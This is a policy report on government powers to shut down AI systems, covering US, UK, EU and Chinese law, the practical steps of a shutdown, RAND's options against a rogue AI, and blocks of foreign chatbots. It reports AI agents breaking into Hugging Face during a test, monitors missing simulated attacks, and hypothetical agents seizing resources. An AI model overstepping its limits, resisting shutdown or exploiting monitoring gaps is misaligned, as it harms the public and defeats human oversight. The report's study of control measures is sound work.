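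Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, counters the commercial objection in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. He predicts that developers who can stop their agents will win more customers, and compares the bill to a car's brakes, which let the driver go faster. This is a good argument for making companies build a shutdown mechanism, but a weaker one for letting the government use it, because customers who remember June may see that power as another way to lose their service.

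Bill Gates doubts that a kill switch is needed. He told NBC that AI systems cannot yet take over computers and resist shutdown, and that Congress should require monitoring instead, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. The Hugging Face breach only partly contradicts him, because the agent entered another company's system but the published accounts do not suggest that OpenAI was unable to stop it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that supports the bill, replies in Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut their systems down. Shutdown also depends on monitoring, since someone has to notice an incident before anyone can end it.

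### Other American bills and the White House accord

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass a simpler proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would have developers install a mechanism in their AI systems that lets people shut them down in an emergency. Unanimous consent skips the usual debate and vote, but one objection defeats the request.

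Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, arguing that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026). His objection stopped the shortcut, but it is little evidence of how the full Senate would have voted. Two weeks later, a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

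Other bills would let the government intervene before a model reaches the public. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. None had become law as of December 4.

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The introduced version would bar states from adding certain duties for AI developers. Trahan's revision would keep stronger state laws, but would set no binding federal safety standards.
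- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

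Officials who can block a model's release can avoid much of the disruption of an emergency shutdown, because no hospital or business depends on the model yet. Blocking release is also their best chance to control an open-weight model. But testers may miss dangers that appear only in use, and a release rule would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began during the developer's testing.

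The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, the president and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors might find a faulty shutdown mechanism, but a voluntary accord cannot give officials the legal power to order a shutdown.

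At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when all unfinished bills lapse. His prospects may improve in the next Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and House Democrats chose Lieu as their caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. A new bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto, and Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost.

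State governments may act sooner. In September Governor Gavin Newsom of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch.

### The British data-centre amendment

In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a bill that updates the country's cybersecurity rules to add a power to shut down data centres and the AI systems in them. The campaign group ControlAI helped with the proposal, and 11 other MPs from several parties supported it. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would require the secretary of state, before using the power, to have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means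 a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

Sobel's text is narrower than the description he gave MPs. He said the power would also apply "where there is sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". Under the text, the catastrophe need not have happened, but a network must already have been compromised. A model that helped someone design a biological weapon would not meet the test unless it also compromised a network.

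The amendment covers preparation in more detail than the American bill. Ministers would make data-centre operators install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel open to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. If ministers believed an operator was breaking these rules, they could close the premises or turn the systems off themselves. Ministers would have to report any shutdown direction to Parliament within seven days. An operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures taken against it or award compensation.

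Sobel put the amendment before the House of Commons on June 16, four days after the Commerce order against Fable 5, but it did not become part of the bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version in the House of Lords in August. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that this version would also put duties on companies that offer AI systems to many people in Britain, wherever their servers are. Companies and operators that failed to prepare could face an unlimited fine, and the individuals responsible could face up to two years in prison.

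The government rejected the idea in September. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), it reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or others developed the same thing. That is a strong argument against relying on a shutdown power to stop foreign attackers, who could use servers in another country. It is much weaker when the dangerous system runs in a British data centre, because turning off the machines would at least stop that copy.

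A month later the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees a much larger change that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both describe investigative powers, and neither mentions a power to shut systems down. Separately, the cybersecurity bill lets ministers issue directions on national security grounds, and they might use one to make a data-centre operator disconnect an AI system. They would have to justify this carefully in law, because they had turned down an explicit power to do the same thing.

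### The European Commission's power over models

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission tell the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawing a product stops its supply, while recalling it means returning or disabling the copies customers already have. The two have nearly the same effect on a hosted model, because the provider can stop answering requests from the EU. Recalling an open-weight model would be nearly impossible, because users can download it and run their own copies.

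Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $14 billion in revenue, 3% is $420 million, the same as three weeks of the American bill's maximum daily fine. Alphabet's maximum would be over $12 billion. The European fine therefore gives the largest companies a much stronger reason to comply, even though it does not grow each day a company refuses.

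The Commission can act without an emergency. It can order a model's withdrawal if that is only "necessary and appropriate". Demanding that a provider reduce a model's risks has a stricter test, because the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. EU law also requires any measure to be proportionate, so the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal over missing paperwork if a milder demand would work.

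The procedure gives the company more protection than H.R. 9917 does. The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue and may accept binding promises instead of imposing a measure. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision, unless the matter is too urgent. It can then challenge the decision in the EU courts, but the measure stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

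The duties on providers took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, so it could not have ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 off the European market when the model was released in June. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, and companies cannot yet know how readily it would withdraw a popular model.

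### China's control of public AI services

Chinese regulators can suspend a public generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a breach of the rules, or if the breach is serious. China has no single AI shutdown law, and this power comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Under the measures, a provider whose service can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can also inspect providers and demand an explanation of their training data and algorithms.

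Illegal content in China includes material that endangers national security or undermines the socialist system, so regulators can act against an AI system without an accident or a loss of control. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI apps, agents and other products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. Most were probably minor products, and shutting down a leading Chinese laboratory's main model would be a much bigger decision. But the campaign shows that Chinese regulators have procedures for acting against AI products and use them often.

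The 2023 measures do not cover research or internal use, so they would not reach a model that a laboratory had trained but never offered to the public. The Cybersecurity Law provides a cruder power that lets officials restrict network communications in a particular area, with the State Council's approval, to protect national security or deal with a major incident. Even before that law existed, the authorities cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots in 2009.

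A provider can ask a higher authority to reconsider a suspension, or sue, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime. Chinese courts also answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to overrule it on a question of national security. Chinese regulators would therefore face much weaker legal barriers than those that slowed the American government.

China has been discussing a comprehensive AI law for years. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft, but the 2025 plan dropped it. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If the law covers development as well as services offered to the public, it could give regulators clear power over unreleased models.

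### Who may order what

| Law and status | Who decides | Trigger | Possible order | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 (US, in force) | President | Proclaimed state or threat of war, for wire facilities | Close or take over communications facilities | Ordinary lawsuit; compensation for owners |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK, in force) | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Urgent threat of serious damage that existing law may not meet | Prohibit activities or requisition property | Parliament within seven days; courts |
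| AI Kill Switch Act (US, in committee at the end of November 2026) | Secretary of homeland security | A covered incident has occurred | Limit users' access, stop inference or shut the system down | Petition within 48 hours, with no pause; D.C. Circuit |
| Data-centre shutdown amendment (UK, rejected by the government in September 2026) | Secretary of state | AI-related network compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Shut down a data centre or AI system | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court |
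| AI Act, Article 93 (EU, enforceable since August 2, 2026) | European Commission | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Usually a hearing first; EU courts, with no automatic pause |
| Generative AI measures (China, in force since August 2023) | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Serious breach, or refusal to correct one | Suspend a public service | Administrative appeal or lawsuit, normally with no pause |

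## Carrying out a shutdown order

A shutdown order takes effect only when somebody cuts off the users or turns off the machines. Anthropic could do this quickly in June because the letter named two products and the company controlled access to both. The law gives little guidance for harder cases. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

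### From the official's desk to the machines

Officials first have to work out which system to stop. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in early July 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion that month without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later. During those four days, a government would not have known which company to send an order to. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

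If nobody knows who runs a system, investigators can look for the hardware, for example by tracing the internet address behind an attack. Barnett and colleagues think this could be easy if the system runs in a few data centres and effectively impossible if it runs on many private machines.

The order then has to reach someone who can act on it and believes it is genuine. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A forged letter from a ministry could fool a night-shift engineer in a similar way. Companies and governments therefore need named contacts and a way to authenticate orders before an emergency starts.

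Under procedures OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident, an automated monitor alerts responders, who must pause the flagged activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The same responders could carry out a government shutdown order. Automated alerts can be unreliable, though. When Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor caught only eight of them consistently and missed the same 20 every time.

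The quickest way to carry out the order is to refuse all users' requests. The company's own staff and agents may still be using the model, so engineers also have to stop inference on the servers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on deployed models, finds that four large providers have only partial procedures for restricting and withdrawing them. Anthropic can slow, suspend and finally end a customer's access for breaking its usage policy. OpenAI emails customers before it retires a model, and AWS helps them move to another, but an emergency order would leave no time for advance notice.

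Agents may also be in the middle of a task when they are shut down. Perez compares them to chemical plants, which operators shut down in a fixed sequence because a sudden loss of power can cause the leak they are trying to prevent. An agent that stopped halfway through moving patient records between two hospital databases could leave some records in neither. Cutting off the model's computing power prevents its next reply, but jobs it has already started can continue. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* therefore recommends that operators also revoke passwords, block access to tools and freeze queues of scheduled tasks. Salesforce's MuleSoft business sells a product for this that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account.

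Training runs and other jobs on rented machines need a separate instruction. The developer can end its own jobs, and may be willing to. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some AI development for two weeks after finding that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under the company's own rules (Fortune, 2026). If a developer refused, the cloud company could suspend the developer's account, but this might also stop harmless services.

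Officials can also have the power cut. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates disconnecting a data centre from its main and backup power as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. This would also cut off any other customers in the building. It would erase whatever the servers held only in working memory, so engineers should first copy the activity logs and the list of running tasks if they have time. Investigators will need these records to find the fault, and the company may need them to challenge the order.

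Inspectors then have to check that the system has stopped. They can measure how much power the data centre draws, allowing for generators on the site, and might use thermal cameras. These methods work best when the whole building is supposed to be off. If engineers have stopped one model and left others running, inspectors will need access to the operator's records. Sending the model a test question from outside shows only whether the public service has closed.

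### Three cases

How many of these steps succeed depends mostly on who holds the copies.

| Step | One company serving one model in one country | Several clouds in several countries | Open-weight model with unknown copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the system | Succeeds once officials know whose it is | Succeeds, but each provider must list its copies | Officials can name the model but not find most copies |
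| Reach the operator | One company | The maker and every cloud company | No central operator |
| Cut off users | Succeeds within hours | Succeeds if every provider cooperates | Succeeds only at known hosting services |
| Stop inference and other jobs | Succeeds | Succeeds wherever the provider complies | Succeeds only on machines the authorities find |
| Cut power | Available as a last resort | Needs foreign help outside the country | Available only at known data centres |
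| Preserve evidence | Succeeds if engineers copy records first | Providers and customers each hold part of the record | Mostly fails |
| Verify the stop | Inspectors can check the site | Inspectors depend on providers and foreign authorities | Nobody can confirm that every copy has stopped |
| Still running afterwards | Tasks already passed to other software | Those tasks, and any copy a provider left on | Private copies at home and abroad |

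The company in the first case still has the weights after the shutdown, so it can restart the model when the government allows it. An order that also required the company to delete the weights would be much harder to reverse.

Claude is an example of the second case. Anthropic can close its own service, but AWS would have to stop the copies on its machines. Google also offers Claude, and has special terms for giving and revoking access to Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and recent versions of Claude Opus. Other operators would have to stop the copies that the US military has installed on its own systems.

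Closing one data centre would be a poor way to shut down a model. Cloud customers pay for services that survive the loss of a building, and A-Team Insight notes that traffic may move to another region. If a minister shut a data centre near London, British companies could still get the same model's answers from Ireland. An order naming the model, sent to the providers' central staff, would work better, at least where the government could make them obey.

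If an open-weight model is dangerous, large cloud companies can stop serving it. This would reduce the number of copies running on powerful hardware, which may be enough if the dangerous use needs thousands of chips, but not if it needs only a desktop computer.

### The cost of stopping a model in use

Few figures exist for the harm that AI outages cause, but cloud failures give a rough idea. On October 20, 2025, a fault at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours, including those of British banks and the UK tax authority. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses alone at between $38 million and $581 million. Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks, but its users could still turn to other models. Neither event shows what it would cost to lose all of a major developer's models for a week.

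The disruption a shutdown causes depends on what people use the model for. A hospital that uses one to draft letters can go back to typing them, but a hospital that uses it to decide which scans a doctor sees first may have too few staff to sort them by hand. At a bank, trading, settlement and risk calculations can share the same data centre, so cutting its power could stop all of them, including those that use no AI. Military units had 180 days to remove Claude, but an emergency order might give them only a few hours. Many programs send requests to a model in the background, and the businesses using them may not learn which model they depend on until it stops.

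Providers can reduce the disruption by moving users to an older model. Anthropic had already done this on a small scale with Fable 5, sending requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. There would probably be enough chips, because stopping the newer model frees the ones it was using. But an older model may fail at tasks that businesses have given the newer one, and careful customers would have to test it before relying on it. It may also share the fault that led to the shutdown.

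A shutdown also doesn't repair damage the system has already done. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants to its own computing. Even if officials stopped the agent within minutes, it could take days to restore the supply of drinking water.

Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may keep happening as agents spread through the economy. Preparation for outages would then be useful repeatedly. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand it.

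### RAND's study of global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines three ways a government could respond if an AI system were running on computers all over the world and threatening large numbers of people. Vermeer chose measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, so the study leaves out local steps such as cutting power to a data centre.

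The most destructive option is to detonate a nuclear weapon in space, which produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, it could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre conductor, possibly enough to ruin small components.

One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one.

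Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Nobody can find out how well the method works without setting off a real pulse. Damage to power grids could leave people less able to respond, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that cutting the power would be better wherever officials know which sites to target.

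Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The companies that run the internet's main networks could withdraw the routing information that directs traffic. Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch off its 13 root servers. Nine of the 12 operators have headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more tractable option. Stored copies of the address list would keep many sites reachable at first, but most lookups would probably fail after a day.
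- Workers could disconnect the places where networks meet. More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables make a complete disconnection infeasible. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would remain.

Any of these ways of disconnecting the internet would hurt people quickly, because payments, industrial controls, traffic systems, public safety and military operations all use it. Vermeer gives no total for the economic damage or loss of life. Disconnection would also only contain the AI system. People would still have to find and remove its copies, without the internet to help them coordinate.

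The third option is specialised counter-AI software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would search for the system's copies and delete them. Defenders could give the hunter whole data centres to run on. But tight limits might make the hunter too weak, and giving it more independence might let it get out of control too. Vermeer considers such software more likely to work and less destructive than the other two options, but nobody has built it and the study does not quantify its effect.

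The study is preliminary, and its estimates for the pulse rest on simple assumptions about area. Still, it gives governments little reason to expect an extreme measure to make up for failing to stop a system early. Vermeer recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand, so that each can act quickly on its own territory.

### What governments have planned and rehearsed

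The best-documented rehearsal in the United States is *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the research organisation RAND. Participants played the National Security Council's senior committee during a global cyberattack. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack, because that shapes how other countries respond. A real government might have to wait longer than a week to find out.

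Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the federal government to prepare for AI emergencies, drawing on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also called for the ability to respond quickly. Both proposals come from outside government.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) identifies several gaps that would delay a shutdown order. Governments and companies have no common framework for analysing a loss of control, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set rules for raising the alarm and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reports compulsory.

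British preparations have similar weaknesses. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, said in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). The first claim is too strong, because the Civil Contingencies Act already gives ministers some emergency powers. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a question to ministers about keeping advanced AI controllable, after the head of MI5 warned that autonomous systems might one day escape human oversight.

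The European Union has rules about stopping AI but appears to have published no exercise on loss of control. Its AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. Businesses using such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Perez points out that the act does not specify who may order the suspension, what evidence it requires or when the system may restart. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 puts AI security on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. The listing shows official concern, but not whether anyone has practised a shutdown.

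Gruetzemacher offers a more detailed plan. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, it proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If a system is working against its operators, officials would escalate through three levels:

1. They increase monitoring and isolate the affected systems.
2. They divide or shut down networks and deny the system computing power, in coordination with other countries.
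3. They shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

Officials would restore services only after removing the threat, since restoring them too early would leave officials facing the same threat again. The plan leaves out detection and verification, although Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when both are poor. His argument is easier to accept for an automatic circuit breaker than for a targeted order, which officials cannot send until they know whose system poses the threat.

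## Enforcing orders against AI services run from abroad

Officials may know whose system poses a threat but find that it runs on servers in another country. Most governments are in this position with ChatGPT and Claude, which American companies make, and with the chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

### Making law and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish a state's right to make rules (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its right to carry them out by arrest, search or seizure (jurisdiction to enforce). A state may make rules about conduct abroad if it has a genuine connection with that conduct, for example because the person responsible is its national, or because the conduct has substantial effects on its territory or threatens its security. But it may not enforce those rules in another state's territory without that state's consent.

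The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the steamer docked in Constantinople. The court found no rule that forbade the prosecution, but it also held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore there, but its police could not have gone to France to arrest him.

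Italy can forbid a Chinese company to process Italians' data, but it cannot send inspectors to shut down servers in Hangzhou. Unless it uses hacking or puts pressure on the chip supply, it can act only on what is inside its own borders, such as the company's subsidiary, money and staff, or the app stores and internet providers that connect it to local users.

### Four blocked chatbots and a social network

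The table compares four orders against chatbots with Brazil's suspension of the social network X. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law.

| Target | Legal basis | In force | How access ended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | March 30 to April 28, 2023 (29 days) | OpenAI shut out Italian users | OpenAI changed the service |
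| DeepSeek, Italy | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | From January 30, 2025; still in force in March 2026 | DeepSeek withdrew its app, but the website stayed reachable | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied |
| Grok, Indonesia | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, Article 9 | January 10 to February 1, 2026 (22 days) | The ministry suspended access | X made written commitments |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, including section 233 | January 11 to 23, 2026 (12 days) | Internet providers blocked it | X added safeguards |
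| X, Brazil | Supreme Court order, after X defied rulings and had no local representative | August 30 to October 8, 2024 (39 days) | Internet providers blocked it | X complied and paid its fines |

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. OpenAI had no recognised European headquarters in March 2023, so any national regulator could act when a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days after the fault, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, signed an emergency order limiting OpenAI's use of Italians' data. Its board ratified the order on April 8, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order belongs at step one of the override scale because the GDPR expressly lets regulators limit or ban data processing.

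OpenAI cut off Italian users itself. On April 11 the Garante offered to suspend the order if the company met a list of conditions by April 30. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with three changes that OpenAI made within weeks: a privacy notice, a way for people to keep their data out of training, and a system for checking users' ages.

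DeepSeek disputed the Garante's authority, whereas OpenAI had complied. When the Garante questioned DeepSeek's two operating companies in January 2025, they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. They also said they had removed the app from Italian stores. The authority found that the website was still accessible, rejected the reply and issued its order the same day, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). In the order, it warned of administrative and criminal penalties, which are hard to impose on a company with no offices outside China.

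Cross-Border Data Forum's description of DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market" seems too strong. In a later decision, AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, described DeepSeek's web chat as accessible from Italy since November 2023 and recorded only the app's removal. AGCM had its own case against DeepSeek, for failing to warn users that the chatbot can produce false information. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reports that AGCM accepted binding commitments DeepSeek had proposed. DeepSeek was apparently willing to cooperate with an Italian regulator when it only had to add warnings.

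### How many people got round the Italian block

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Italy with other EU countries to estimate how users responded to the ChatGPT block. The share of Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of a hard-to-block version of the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9%. Neither figure measures how many people reached ChatGPT.

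Evidence from programmers suggests that many did not get around Italy's block on ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal on the code-sharing site GitHub. When Italian developers lost ChatGPT, their output fell by 6.4% relative to that of developers in the other two countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall drop, and a rise among less experienced developers, but they looked at only the first four working days. The block lasted four weeks, so the longer study is better evidence of its effect. A fall of that size would be hard to explain if nearly everyone had found a way round the block.

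### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

In January 2026, X users were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people without their consent, including some of children. The Malaysian communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on January 3 and 8, demanding technical safeguards. X's replies focused on letting users report bad images, according to Bernama, Malaysia's news agency. The regulator considered this inadequate because the risk came from the tool's design. On January 11, it told internet providers to block Grok's website and app.

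Both countries could act fast because they routinely block websites. Indonesia's ministry blocked more than 2.7 million pieces of online content in 2025, about three-quarters of them related to gambling, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, attributes the Grok blocks more to this experience, political incentives and concern for international reputation than to religious conservatism.

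Malaysia restored access to Grok after meeting X's representatives and receiving confirmation that the required safeguards were in place. Indonesia restored access based on written promises, and an official quoted in RRI's *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026) said the ministry could review the decision at any time. The blocks probably helped produce these concessions, but X also faced pressure elsewhere. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reported that authorities in the European Union, India and France were also scrutinising Grok.

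### Subsidiaries, bank accounts and staff

A blocked company loses its local users. A government can do more damage if the company also has money or employees in the country, and Brazil used both against X.

Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X to remove certain accounts, and X refused. On August 17, 2024, Musk announced that X would close its Brazilian office, accusing Moraes of threats. This left X without the local representative that Brazilian law requires, and Moraes suspended the network when it missed a 24-hour deadline to appoint one. Internet providers began blocking it within hours, cutting off about 20 million users. Five justices, including Moraes, upheld the suspension.

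Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, the satellite internet company Musk controls. In September he had R$18.35 million (just over $3 million) moved from those accounts to the treasury, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). Making one company pay another's fines because they share an owner stretches the usual rule that companies are liable only for their own debts, so that order fits step two of the override scale.

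Anyone who used a VPN to reach X also risked a fine of R$50,000 a day, about $8,900. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre decisão do STF sobre VPNs* (2024) accepted the block as proportionate but called the fine on users disproportionate and inconsistent with the court's own precedents on digital rights. In mid-September a change to X's network made the site accessible again for many Brazilians. The court threatened to fine X R$5 million a day if it kept evading the order, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Brazil's Top Court Orders X Not to Circumvent Ban* (2024) reports.

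X gave in within days and named a legal representative. The court lifted the suspension on October 8, after X had paid R$28.6 million in fines. An analyst quoted by NPR (2024) attributed X's reversal to money, since Brazil was X's third-largest market and its advertisers could manage without the platform. A company whose chatbot earns little in the country that blocks it would have less reason to comply.

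Threats against staff can work faster than fines. In 2021 India threatened to arrest employees of Twitter (now X), Facebook and WhatsApp over posts about farmers' protests. The same year, Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app from their stores after the authorities reportedly threatened to prosecute their local employees. But a company can end the threat by moving its employees out of the country or closing its office, as X did in Brazil.

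Courts can put gentler pressure on a subsidiary. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission their main privacy regulator in the EU. In August 2024, the commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on European users' public posts. The case ended the next month after X agreed to stop permanently. The commission also persuaded Meta to postpone similar training for nearly a year, and neither company had to withdraw a service.

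A subsidiary can also protect a company. Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in one EU country answers mostly to that country's regulator. The Irish commission recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, but Italy's Garante continued its own case and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine because authority had passed to Ireland. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. It also cites the campaign group noyb, which said in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines on large technology companies. Billions of euros in fines were still under appeal.

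### Providers with no assets in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply to a foreign company that sells nothing in the EU if people there use its system's output. If a firm in Singapore ran a hiring tool on its own servers and sent the rankings to an employer in Lyon, the act would cover the firm.

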